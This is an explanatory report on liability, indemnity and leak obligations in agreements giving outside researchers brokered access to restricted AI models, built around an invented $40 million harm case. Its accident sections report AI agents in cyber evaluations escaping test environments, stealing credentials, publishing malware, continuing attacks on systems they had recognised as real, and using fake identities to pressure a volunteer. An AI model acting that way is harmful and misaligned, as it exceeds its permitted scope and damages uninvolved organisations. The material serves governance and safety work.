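# Liability, indemnity and security obligations in brokered model access agreements

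## The parties, their contracts and the losses to be divided

A brokered model access agreement is a contract, or a set of linked contracts, that lets outside researchers study a restricted AI model through an intermediary. The *developer* is the company that built the model and controls access to it. The *broker* vets researchers and arranges or hosts their access. The *researcher* is the outside person or team doing the study, and the *host institution*, usually a university, employs the researcher and normally signs on the researcher's behalf. The agreement has to settle what the researcher may do with the model and who pays if someone misuses it, leaks a secret or damages a third party's computers.

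The case for a broker starts from Harrington and Vermeulen's (2024) finding that developers acted as gatekeepers, free to favour research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Their study, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers for the data-rights agency AWO, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. An independent body might choose more fairly, but it would also be another organisation, quite possibly a small one, between the company that owns the model and the person using it.

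No common agreement for brokered access was in use in May 2026. The evidence on dividing responsibility therefore comes from published proposals, data use agreements in health research and official statistics, and the direct agreements that developers sign with *evaluators*, organisations that test models without a broker. A clause that works in one of these settings may not work in another.

### What the researcher can reach

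How much can go wrong depends partly on how much access the researcher has to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, a researcher can send the model queries and read its outputs. With grey-box access, the researcher also sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the researcher can inspect the whole system and fine-tune it (train it further). Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that the access they need varies greatly by research area. A broker therefore probably cannot use the same access clause for every researcher.

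Shallow access can still be dangerous. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, but some let evaluators query a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues class these queries as black-box access. The helpful-only version helps evaluators find the upper limit of what a model can do, but the same paper gives the example of a malicious evaluator who asks it for help with a cyberattack.

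In a hypothetical case, a non-profit broker gives a postdoctoral researcher at a public university access to an unreleased model with its refusals removed, and an event then causes $40 million of harm. The broker has $3 million in reserves and $10 million of insurance, and the university has $20 million of insurance. If both insurers paid in full and the broker spent all its reserves, that would cover $33 million. The university, the developer or the people who suffered the harm would have to bear the remaining $7 million. The $33 million is optimistic, because insurers pay only for events that their policies cover.

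### Three ways to connect the parties

In a chain of two contracts, the developer signs with the broker, and the broker signs with the university. The main attraction is that the developer deals with one counterparty, however many researchers the broker admits. The drawback is privity, the rule that in general only the parties to a contract can sue each other for breaking it.

Suppose the postdoc in the invented case runs an experiment outside the approved plan. The university's contract with the broker binds it to the plan, but the developer never signed that contract. The developer therefore has no claim for breach against the university, and usually none against the postdoc, who may have signed only a page of user rules for the broker. The developer has to sue the broker under the contract between them, assuming the broker promised there that researchers would keep to their plans. The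 broker then has to recover what it can from the university under their contract. If the loss is $40 million, the broker has only $13 million to pay it, and the developer could recover more only if the broker, or its liquidator, collected money from the university.

Privity blocks only claims for breach of contract. A developer whose trade secrets leak can often sue the person who wrongly disclosed them, and a copyright owner can sue an infringer, even without a contract between them. The gap in the developer's remedies is widest when the researcher breaches the agreement but breaks no other rule, for example by running an unapproved experiment that exposes no secret. Negligence law does not reliably fill this gap, because common-law courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

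Drafters have two usual responses. The first, a *flow-down clause*, obliges the broker to impose on the university the same duties that the broker owes the developer. The US HIPAA Privacy Rule, for example, requires a researcher who receives a "limited data set" (patient records without names and other direct identifiers) to enter a data use agreement first, and to ensure that any agents who receive the records accept the same restrictions. In a model access chain, a similar clause would keep the broker from promising the developer more than it can demand from the university, but would not, on its own, let the developer sue the university.

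To let the developer enforce particular terms, the broker's contract with the university needs a *third-party rights clause* that says so. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 gives effect to such clauses, and American courts reach a similar result for outsiders whom the parties intended to benefit. Many English commercial contracts exclude the Act in their standard wording, so a broker that borrows a template could remove the developer's right by accident.

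If the developer promises the broker that it will not sue over good-faith research, a researcher who did not sign that contract may be unable to rely on the promise unless the contract gives researchers the right to enforce it.

NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* shows how one public body has handled a chain of contracts. It is a template for a direct agreement between an AI provider and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so it is not a brokered research agreement, although NIST stands between the provider and the people who test its system. The provider keeps the system on its own servers and supplies access credentials, while NIST's contractors build the interface and manage the test users. NIST stays responsible for its obligations "whether or not delegated" to those contractors, and an appendix lets contractors do the work only in compliance with the agreement's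 terms. However, no clause gives the provider a right to enforce those terms against a contractor. That may be acceptable to a provider when the intermediary is a federal agency, though claims against NIST fall under the Federal Tort Claims Act and other federal statutes. The same terms would protect the provider less if the intermediary were a non-profit with $3 million in the bank.

If the developer, broker and university all sign the same contract, privity no longer prevents the developer from suing the university over the postdoc's breach, or the university from holding the developer to its own promises. However, a broker with forty host institutions would face forty negotiations involving the developer's lawyers, unless the parties settle a master text that each new university joins by signing a short form. The contract also has to specify whether the broker and university are each liable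 for their own share of a loss or for the whole of it. If each is liable for the whole, the developer will tend to pursue whichever has more insurance, which in the invented case is the university.

Under **accreditation followed by a direct contract**, the broker vets the postdoc, certifies the result and steps back, and the developer signs directly with the university. The developer gets an ordinary contract claim against an institution with $20 million of insurance. The broker has less exposure, mostly to claims that it failed to vet the postdoc with reasonable care. However, the developer regains much of the gatekeeping power that the broker was supposed to dilute, because it drafts the terms and can decline to sign.

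### Whose losses

*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (March 2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, groups the risks of outside access by who bears them. It lists legal liability for researchers, security risks for companies, and privacy risks for people whose data an evaluation might reveal, but no risks for a broker. NTIA concluded that somebody must vet researchers and monitor their access, but it did not consider what happens to a broker that does this badly. A brokered agreement needs to cover the broker's risks, as well as risks to outsiders other than the people in the data.

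The *developer's own losses* are mostly losses of secrets. Companies' central concerns are leaked intellectual property, reverse engineering and compromise of the model, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think-tank. Even fairly modest access can expose some secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that a researcher who sees the model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture. Secrets can also leak through publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned that findings would reveal trade secrets.

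*Outsiders' losses* could be far larger. A researcher might use the model to attack someone, or the model might do damage that no human asked for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI ran that test itself, without a broker or visiting academic, but a brokered experiment with loose enough permissions could have a similar result. Because outsiders have not signed the agreement among the developer, broker and university, it generally cannot limit their claims. They can sue any of the three that the law holds responsible, and the agreement only determines who reimburses whom afterwards.

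The *researcher's losses* include those from being sued. NTIA had in mind claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and circumventing a company's controls. A researcher can also lose the access a project depends on. Harrington and Vermeulen recorded suspensions of researchers' accounts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The host institution shares much of this exposure because employers are commonly liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

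Some of the *broker's losses* are other parties' losses passed on to it. In a chain of contracts, it can owe the developer for something the university's employee did. It can also owe outsiders if its own carelessness contributed to the harm. Developers may lose confidence in the broker after a serious incident, and it cannot operate without them.

In the invented case, the developer's position depends largely on which kind of loss makes up the $40 million. If it is the value of the developer's stolen secrets, the developer is the claimant and wants the broker and university to pay as much as possible. If it is damage to a hospital network, the developer may well be the first defendant and seek contributions from others. An agreement written only to deal with stolen secrets may not cover the hospital's losses.

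### What proposals for intermediaries say about responsibility

The people who first proposed intermediaries wrote at length about who should choose the researchers but little about who should pay. The last of Harrington and Vermeulen's eight recommendations, made in August 2024, was an independently mediated access programme. It would help select and vet researchers, allocate subsidised access, and authorise the use of models and documents through a special interface or a closed test environment. They suggested that publicly funded bodies or an industry-funded organisation could run it voluntarily, but thought legislation might be necessary.

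Their report describes several versions, which would put the broker in quite different legal positions. In one, from Liang and colleagues at Stanford, a review board recommends research proposals and the developer makes the final decision. That would fit accreditation followed by a direct contract. Another borrows from Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers researchers' access to the data of large online platforms. A platform can refuse a vetted request only if it lacks the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. A developer under a similar rule would have much less choice about whom it contracts with, and could fairly argue that it should bear less of the loss.

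The only version that deals with responsibility for misuse comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that developers delegate authorisation to trusted third parties such as universities, government bodies or civil society organisations. Each would hold an API key, the credential that lets software send requests to a model, and could admit its own network of researchers. In return, the third parties "would be responsible for any misuse tied to their API keys". In contract terms, this is most naturally a chain in which the broker answers to the developer for everyone it admits.

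The rule has some merit, because the organisation that picks the researchers is well placed to check them and will check harder if it bears some of the consequences of their misconduct. But "responsible" could mean paying for the damage or losing the key. The rule also covers only misuse, meaning deliberate use for a purpose the agreement does not permit, so it leaves out honest mistakes and accidental leaks. And the broker in the invented case cannot pay $40 million, whatever it has promised. A small organisation facing that bill would probably decline the role or admit only the safest applicants from the best-known universities, which would undo much of the fairness Longpre and colleagues wanted.

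Harrington and Vermeulen adopted the idea five months later and kept the phrase about responsibility for misuse without developing it. They called for a consultation on the programme's institutional design, levels of access, infrastructure, retention, confidentiality and publication, but did not include liability.

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) later proposed a more intrusive role for the intermediary. They were concerned that developers want to hide their models from evaluators, while evaluators want to hide their tests from developers. They suggested a neutral party with full visibility into the evaluation, which could verify the relevant facts and disclose them to each side. They expected resistance because model owners would have to give up some control. This design would probably make the broker more useful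 but also increase its legal exposure, because a broker that could see the whole evaluation would find it hard to claim afterwards that it did not know what the researcher was doing.

By May 2026 there were still no common terms for any of this. Hurel and colleagues, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, found no shared international standard or framework for giving third parties access to frontier models. They described access decisions as ad hoc and security expectations as inconsistent. In their table of security controls, they assign each control either to the developer alone or as a joint responsibility, with no separate category for brokers.

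Nobody appears to have published a draft brokered agreement between then and early December 2026. Recent work has concerned direct arrangements between evaluators and developers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in September, calls for standardised conditions and cites the terms of an existing standard, AEF-1, as one example. The same month, Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out four areas that an agreement between evaluator and developer should cover (access rights, security and information handling, evaluator independence, and legal protections) and suggested contractual templates to save drafting from scratch. Anthropic gave the non-profit evaluator METR employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November,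 as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A future broker could borrow clauses from these two-party arrangements but would still have to write the clauses covering its own role.

### Data use agreements as a model

The longest experience with lending sensitive material to academics comes from outside AI, in data use agreements. A *data use agreement* is a contract that sets the conditions on which a data holder lets a researcher use restricted data. It closely resembles a model access agreement in several respects. The holder has an asset that loses its protection once copied, the researcher works for an institution that can sign the contract and carry insurance, and the contract has to control purpose, security and onward sharing.

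Some data arrangements have an intermediary too. Longpre and colleagues cite the University of Michigan, which acted as trusted intermediary for independent research on Meta's social media data. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), a paper on access to social media platforms, describes the US Census Bureau's research data centres as a proven model, with 37 secure locations, hundreds of projects a year and consistently high researcher satisfaction with access to data. That is good evidence that secure access can work at scale, but a broker cannot learn from it who would pay after a failure.

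The comparison weakens when we consider what the asset can do. A dataset mainly endangers the people described in it, through disclosure. The holder knows roughly how many records it has lent and can often work out whom to warn after a leak. It can also check results before releasing them. *The Accountability Paradox* describes secure enclaves where researchers submit code to run on the platform's data and receive only aggregate outputs that have passed a disclosure review.

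A model can also leak if someone copies its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or extracts personal information from its training data. Data use agreements are a reasonable guide for those events. But a model can also write instructions for an attack, or take actions through the tools its users connect to it. Reviewing what leaves the enclave does not help much if the researcher came to study the dangerous text and has already read it, or if the model has reached another company's servers before the review. The possible victims are then people whom neither the developer nor the broker could have listed in advance. A data holder can estimate its worst case from the number of records, but the parties in the invented case have no such number to help them set the amount of insurance.

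## Misuse, mistakes and accidents during approved research

The $40 million of harm in the invented case could arise in four ways. The postdoc might deliberately *misuse* the model, for example to break into a hospital's network for money. The postdoc might be doing *authorised adversarial testing*, asking the model for attack code because the approved study measures how good its attack code is. On screen, this may look identical to misuse. The postdoc might make a *careless departure from the protocol* while trying to run the approved study, perhaps by leaving a test machine connected to the internet. Or the *model might cause harm that nobody intended*, even though everyone has followed the plan.

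One event can belong to two of these groups. For example, a model is more likely to damage an outsider's system if somebody has carelessly left a connection open. Misuse also includes acts that are not crimes, such as a postdoc deliberately running a second, unapproved experiment out of curiosity. The postdoc means no harm but has used the access for a purpose the agreement does not permit. Breach of contract does not usually depend on intent, so a university that promised to keep to the plan is in breach whether its researcher was curious or stealing. A drafter who wants lighter consequences for the postdoc than for the thief has to write them into the agreement.

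### Drawing the lines in a permitted-use clause

A permitted-use clause sets out what the researcher may do with the access. For example, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares human genetic data under a standard data use agreement called the Data Use Certification, which allows researchers to use the data "solely in connection with the approved research project" described in their access request. That description is one or two paragraphs long. Researchers must submit a new request for a new use and an amendment for a change to the project.

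For a dataset, NIH can name the project, ban a few acts such as trying to identify the people in the data, and leave the method to the researcher. This works fairly well because the main danger is who sees the records.

In model research, the approved activity may itself be dangerous. Suppose the broker copies NIH's clause and approves a project for "measuring the model's ability to attack hospital software". Running the model's attack code against a working hospital would arguably be connected with that project. Developers commonly ban harmful outputs in their terms for ordinary users, but if the broker does the same, the postdoc will breach the contract as soon as an experiment succeeds.

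Another of NIH's terms would transfer even less well to model access agreements. The university and its researchers declare that they know of no significant potential for the research to harm the participants, their communities or US national security, and they promise to tell NIH within 24 hours if they learn of any. A team testing whether a model can attack hospitals could not honestly make an equivalent declaration.

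NIH's rule on identification offers a better pattern. It bars researchers from identifying the people in the data unless their ethics board has approved a protocol for doing so. A model access agreement could likewise ban producing attack code except under an approved protocol. The protocol would need to specify the version of the model, the safeguards that are switched off, the systems the researcher may attack, whether the model can reach the internet, and when the test must stop. Charnock and colleagues' paper on dangerous capability evaluations lists "rules of engagement" among the legal safeguards available to developers. Conventional security testers use such rules to agree targets and methods with a client before they start.

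For the invented case, the central wording might be:

> The Researcher may elicit attack code from the Model and may run it only against the systems listed in Schedule 1. The Researcher may not allow the Model to act on any other system.

This draws a usable line between the approved test and everything else, but the second sentence leaves unclear whether the postdoc has "allowed" the model to act elsewhere if it finds a way out that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The developer will argue that the clause guarantees a result, and the university will respond that it only forbids carelessness. If the parties intend the university to be liable only for carelessness, they should list the precautions it must take and make it liable for omitting them.

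### Who answers for the researcher

The postdoc is personally liable, because people are generally liable for harm they cause through carelessness or deliberate wrongdoing, even at work. The postdoc may also have accepted the broker's user rules. But a postdoc's salary would cover little of the $40 million.

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit as part of their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. A mistake during an approved experiment easily counts as part of the job, but deliberate misuse for private ends often does not. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who had leaked colleagues' payroll data because of a grudge. A university could make much the same argument about a postdoc who attacked a hospital for money. American courts also ask whether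 the employee was acting, at least in part, for the employer.

Employer liability may also not cover a doctoral student or a co-author at another institution, because they may not be employees. If the employer is a public university in the United States, state law may limit the damages it can owe or require claimants to use a special court. An outsider could still argue that the university itself was careless, for instance because nobody supervised the postdoc, but would have to prove it.

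A host institution can close some of these gaps by promising the broker in a contract that everyone on the project will keep to the terms, including people it does not employ and people who act for private reasons. That promise does not depend on employment law, and it is the university's main exposure for misuse, where vicarious liability is weakest. However, privity ordinarily prevents the hospital from suing on the promise.

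### The NIH Data Use Certification as a template

NIH's data use agreement is a detailed example of an institution's promise. It does not deal with anything a model might do, but NIH's position partly resembles a broker's, because other institutions submit the genetic data and set limits on its use, and NIH binds researchers to those limits. The current text has applied since 25 January 2025. It may change, since NIH consulted on a draft policy for controlled-access data between December 2025 and March 2026, according to NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

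The agreement is between NIH, the principal investigator who leads the project, and the investigator's home institution. An official with authority to bind the institution signs for it. The principal investigator must be a permanent employee at about the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist, and NIH expressly excludes postdoctoral fellows, students and trainees. The postdoc in the invented case could not have applied, so a permanent colleague would have had to apply and take responsibility for the postdoc's work.

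Staff and trainees who work on the project under the investigator's direct oversight become approved users, and so does the university's IT director. Collaborators at other universities must apply through their own institutions. If the investigator hires a contractor, NIH expects the contract to include a flow-down clause that imposes NIH's terms on the contractor's employees. An investigator who changes jobs must close the project, and the new employer must sign before the work resumes. A model broker could copy these rules almost unchanged. Under them, an institution has accepted responsibility for nearly everyone with access.

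The university certifies that the description of the research is truthful and accurate and that the investigator is in good standing. Together with the approved users, it accepts responsibility for ensuring that research staff agree to the terms and use the data appropriately. Its signing official attests that the university has followed the relevant laws and policies, and that the departments concerned, such as IT and research ethics, have reviewed the rules. Access lasts one year. The investigator must then report on the work and either renew the project or close it and destroy the data, except for encrypted copies the university needs to keep for its records.

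The certificate of accuracy is probably the hardest of these for a university to give with confidence. A research office administrator can check an employment record, but may be unable to tell whether a technical paragraph reveals a study's real purpose. In model research, the administrator would need help from someone who understands the experiment, because two nearly identical prompts can be used for a legitimate test and a crime.

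Under the agreement, no party indemnifies any other, and each is liable for losses it incurs through its own activities, with NIH's liability limited by the Federal Tort Claims Act. NIH relies mainly on its control of access, which it can end at any time and for any reason. This approach has at least handled many requests, with 42,292 approved by July 2018 (NIH, 2018). The accompanying table of incidents also includes mistakes by data suppliers, such as an investigator who submitted a dataset whose identifier codes were not random enough. A model access agreement should likewise cover errors by the developer and the broker as well as the researcher.

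### Bryan Pesta and Cleveland State University

A dispute over earlier versions of the same agreement shows how the terms work when a project goes wrong. Judge Helene White described the events in *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ. et al*, a November 2025 opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. In 2018, Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State, a public university in Ohio, made three relevant requests to NIH, all concerning data from a study of around 10,000 adolescents in the Philadelphia area.

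In April Pesta proposed to study sex differences in cognitive ability. In July he proposed to study whether ancestry predicts mental health. In September he proposed to study polygenic scores, which summarise a person's genetic information to help predict a trait, and how the method of constructing them affected their validity across ethnic groups. In August 2019 Pesta and three co-authors published a paper that purported to support a partly genetic explanation for average differences in intelligence between African Americans and European Americans. Researchers at other institutions complained the following month.

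NIH ruled in May 2021 that Pesta had broken the terms by doing research on intelligence that did not match the mental-health project in the July request, uploading some of the data to an unapproved online service with a server in the Netherlands, and failing to report the 2019 paper when renewing access. NIH barred Pesta from its controlled data for three years. It rejected an appeal in August, citing further violations because a co-author appeared to hold some of the data and had refused to destroy it. A university committee then found four instances of research misconduct, and Cleveland State dismissed Pesta in February 2022.

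Pesta sued university officials, alleging that they had acted because of the paper's content. The district court ruled for the officials, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed. Both courts ruled on free speech and did not have to decide who had broken a contract, and NIH was not a party. But White examined NIH's findings and concluded that Pesta had not meaningfully undermined them.

The argument over the September request is the most useful part for anyone drafting a permitted-use clause. Pesta argued that the request covered the paper because it mentioned intelligence and proposed separate analyses of white and African American samples. Cleveland State's own research integrity officer testified, with an "I guess", that Pesta could do the research under that request. White disagreed, because the request proposed to compare ways of constructing scores, whereas the paper drew causal conclusions about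 racial differences. A short project description is a poor basis for deciding who owes $40 million if a university's integrity officer and a federal judge can read it so differently.

Pesta called the failure to get approval for the upload an "oversight", which would make it a careless departure, but the university's committee found that he had acted knowingly. NIH could find a violation without deciding which was true, because the terms forbade sharing the data with anyone outside the approved request. The university's rules, however, required at least recklessness for a finding of misconduct. If a model agreement reserves its heaviest consequences for deliberate misuse, someone will have to investigate intent, and the parties should decide in advance who will do it.

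NIH told the university to make sure the data were destroyed and to account for its training and remedial measures, but White's opinion does not show that the university had to pay anything. White also noted that university officials had certified Pesta's compliance in late 2019 and 2020, after a letter had warned them about the upload. She called this negligent "at most". Pesta's lawyer, Kelly (2026), placed more blame on the university in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. Kelly argues that a "three-way contract" gave the university ultimate responsibility for the data, and that nobody else responsible there seems even to have been questioned.

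NIH's published text gives that reading only limited support. Both the current version and the one it replaced in 2025 make the university and the approved users responsible for appropriate use, without ranking them. That ambiguity mattered less when the consequences were a ban and a dismissal. If a hospital had lost $40 million, the university and its professor would have argued over which of them had to pay.

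### Accidents in the 2026 cyber evaluations

An AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) can reach an outsider's computer without anyone asking it to. Two accounts from the summer of 2026 describe this, both involving evaluators that worked with developers without a broker.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

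In one incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model extracted login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It carried on in all four runs, even though its written reasoning had identified the system as real. In another incident, the model published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had never targeted. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

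Anthropic found these events in six of the 141,006 test runs it searched, or roughly one in 23,500. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and Anthropic acknowledged that both could have checked the internet routes beforehand and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. It promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That promise describes how Anthropic's engineers intend to work and does not settle each company's share of legal responsibility. This account of a joint failure also comes from only one of the companies involved.

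Irregular had a similar incident with OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a misconfigured environment at Irregular had let the models reach the internet and exploit a real website, again because a fictional target's name matched a real domain. A broker hosting research for several developers would concentrate risk in the same way, since one faulty setting could affect all of them.

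The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, disclosed a different kind of accident the same day. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it conceded that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

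AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI noted that the task instructions identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors.

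The accidents in the two accounts need different contract clauses. Anthropic and Irregular both meant the environment to be sealed, so a contract that required isolation and named the party responsible for checking it would have identified who was in breach. AISI's open connection was part of its design. The weakness lay in the protocol itself, so a clause that penalises only departures from the protocol would not cover such an accident. The people who approve a plan therefore need to bear some responsibility for its contents. OpenAI has said it will review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access, and sets rules for isolation, monitoring and stopping. A developer that vets a protocol this closely will find it harder to blame the researcher for everything in it.

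### What the affected outsiders could claim

The organisations that the Claude models broke into had not agreed to take part in any research. Their most natural claim would be in *negligence*. They would have to show that a defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Neither Anthropic nor AISI mentions a lawsuit, so any account of how a court would treat these facts is largely inference.

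Carelessness might not be hard to show. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Adding that would have taken almost no effort. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and a claimant would ask why this one was different. AISI's best defence is that it had not anticipated conduct this extensive and severe, and that earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. That defence will be much weaker for anyone who runs a similar test after August 2026.

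Loss is a bigger obstacle, because a negligence claim normally fails if nobody suffered damage, and AISI's investigation suggests that nobody did. A company that had to investigate a break-in and rebuild its systems has costs, but a court may class some of them as purely financial and refuse to compensate them. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's account also had weak passwords or unprotected entry points. A defendant would argue that these organisations were partly at fault and ask for any damages to be reduced.

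A hospital that sued would also need proof, but the logs belong to the developer, the evaluator or the broker. Even when METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices, they could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on embedded assessments. The hospital could ask a court to order disclosure, but only of records that somebody had kept. A brokered agreement should therefore say who keeps the records and for how long.

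If several parties' carelessness combines to cause the same harm, *joint and several liability* may apply. Each party is then liable to the victim for the whole loss, although the victim can recover it only once. A party that pays more than its share can seek a contribution from the others. England generally applies joint and several liability, but many American states have restricted or abolished it, so some or all defendants there owe only their own shares.

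Suppose a court finds the university 50 per cent responsible for the hospital's $40 million loss, the broker 40 per cent and the developer 10 per cent. Their shares are $20 million, $16 million and $4 million. The university's insurance covers its share, but the broker has only $13 million. If each defendant owes only its own share, the hospital loses the missing $3 million. Under joint and several liability, it can collect that $3 million from the developer or the university. It could also demand the full $40 million from the developer and leave the developer to pursue the broker. A wealthy developer therefore has good reason to care about precautions that the contract assigns to others.

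Some campaigners want to extend this rule. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template bill for American states, would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective frontier model, to the extent that their conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause. A "deployer" includes anyone who uses or operates the model, or makes it available to others, so the term could cover both the university and a broker that hosts access. Defendants could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted autonomously. The bill would also void any promise by others in the chain to indemnify the developer for liability under the Act. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

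Even without such a law, a clause among the three parties that made the postdoc solely responsible for accidents would not stop the hospital from suing the developer.

### The invented case in four variants

**The postdoc attacks the hospital for ransom.** This is misuse and breaches almost any permitted-use clause. The university may persuade a court that the crime had nothing to do with the postdoc's job, which would defeat the hospital's vicarious liability claim. The university would still be bound by its promise to the broker if that promise covered deliberate wrongdoing. The hospital would probably then argue that the developer and the broker were careless to give the postdoc a model without refusals. They would reply that the postdoc's crime, not their carelessness, was the legal cause of the loss. Courts often accept that argument, but less readily when the defendant's precautions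 were meant to prevent exactly that crime. A lot would then depend on how well the broker had vetted the postdoc.

**The postdoc follows the protocol exactly, but the broker's list of approved targets contains a real hospital's address.** The work is authorised adversarial testing, so neither the postdoc nor the university has breached the permitted-use clause. The university might have a claim against the broker. But the developer and the broker cannot give permission on the hospital's behalf. The hospital can sue the broker for compiling the list carelessly, and it can sue the university if a reasonable researcher would have checked the address before starting. The mistaken names in the Irregular tests suggest that a second check would be worthwhile.

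**Liability is easiest to allocate when someone carelessly departs from the protocol.** In this variant, the protocol requires a sealed machine, but the postdoc connects it to the internet to download a tool and forgets to disconnect it, and the model then reaches the hospital's systems. The university has broken its promise to the broker and is very likely to be vicariously liable to the hospital, subject to whatever protection state law gives a public university. The broker may also be at fault if it had agreed to monitor the connection and did not notice it for a week. The hospital could then sue the broker too, and the university could seek a contribution from it.

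**The protocol allows internet access for downloading tools, and everyone follows it, but the model damages the hospital's network.** The contract's wording can determine who bears the whole loss. The university has kept its promise if it agreed to take listed precautions and took them. If it promised that the model would not act on any other system, it is arguably in breach even though its staff did nothing wrong.

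Whichever wording applies, the hospital has to show that somebody was careless. Its best argument is that the plan was careless, which could implicate every party that approved it. If the court decides that the plan was reasonable by the standards of the time, the hospital may be unable to recover the $40 million in negligence. It would then need another ground, such as a product liability claim that the model was defective, most obviously against the developer.

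## Leaks and the duty to report them

A *leak* is a deliberate or accidental disclosure of protected material to someone not entitled to it. Suppose that no hospital suffers any damage in the invented case, and that the $40 million is the value of developer secrets that leaked from the postdoc's project. How much of that loss anyone can still prevent depends mainly on what leaked.

### What can escape

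*Model weights* are the hardest leaked material to recover. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, train away its refusals and pass it on. Revoking the researcher's access achieves almost nothing, because the copy runs without the developer's servers. A court can order only identified holders to delete their copies.

*Access credentials*, such as passwords and API keys, are much easier to deal with because the developer can cancel a stolen key within minutes. But somebody has to notice the theft first, and cancelling the key does not undo what the thief has already done with it. Hurel and colleagues list credential compromise and "access persistence" as separate risks. A broker should plan for both, since a forgotten key that still works after the project ends is also useful to a thief.

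*Outputs and transcripts* need different responses depending on the leak. If a leaked transcript contains working attack code, nobody can retrieve it, but the code loses most of its value once the owner of the vulnerable software fixes the flaw, so warning that owner quickly will usually do more good than revoking the researcher's access. Revocation helps more when someone is collecting outputs in bulk to train an imitation of the model, because it stops them from collecting more.

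*Confidential facts about the developer* include the size of an unreleased model and its launch date. A researcher can't unlearn a fact, so revoking access only stops them from learning more. Many of these secrets expire, however. For example, the duty to keep a launch date secret can end once the model launches.

The evaluator's test material can also leak to the developer, which was one of Bucknall and colleagues' concerns about mutual privacy. A developer that obtains the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's later scores would mean little. The evaluator can write new questions, but that takes time and makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Revoking the researcher's access does not help, because the developer's servers receive the questions whenever the researcher runs the test.

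### The LLaMA weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers who applied. Meta did not use a broker. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then many people had downloaded the files.

The link to the weights was public, so Meta did not need a notification clause to learn of the leak. Its licence did not allow recipients to republish the weights, so it had a claim against whoever leaked them, but it never publicly identified that person. Because the strangers who downloaded the files had not signed anything, Meta would have had to rely on copyright or trade secret law against them, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

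Meta bore the harm from the leak, losing control over who used the model and having to answer questions from two US senators. That harm is hard to value in money, particularly because Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for public download that July. A developer claiming $40 million for leaked weights would have to prove how much their secrecy had been worth.

### Confidentiality and onward sharing

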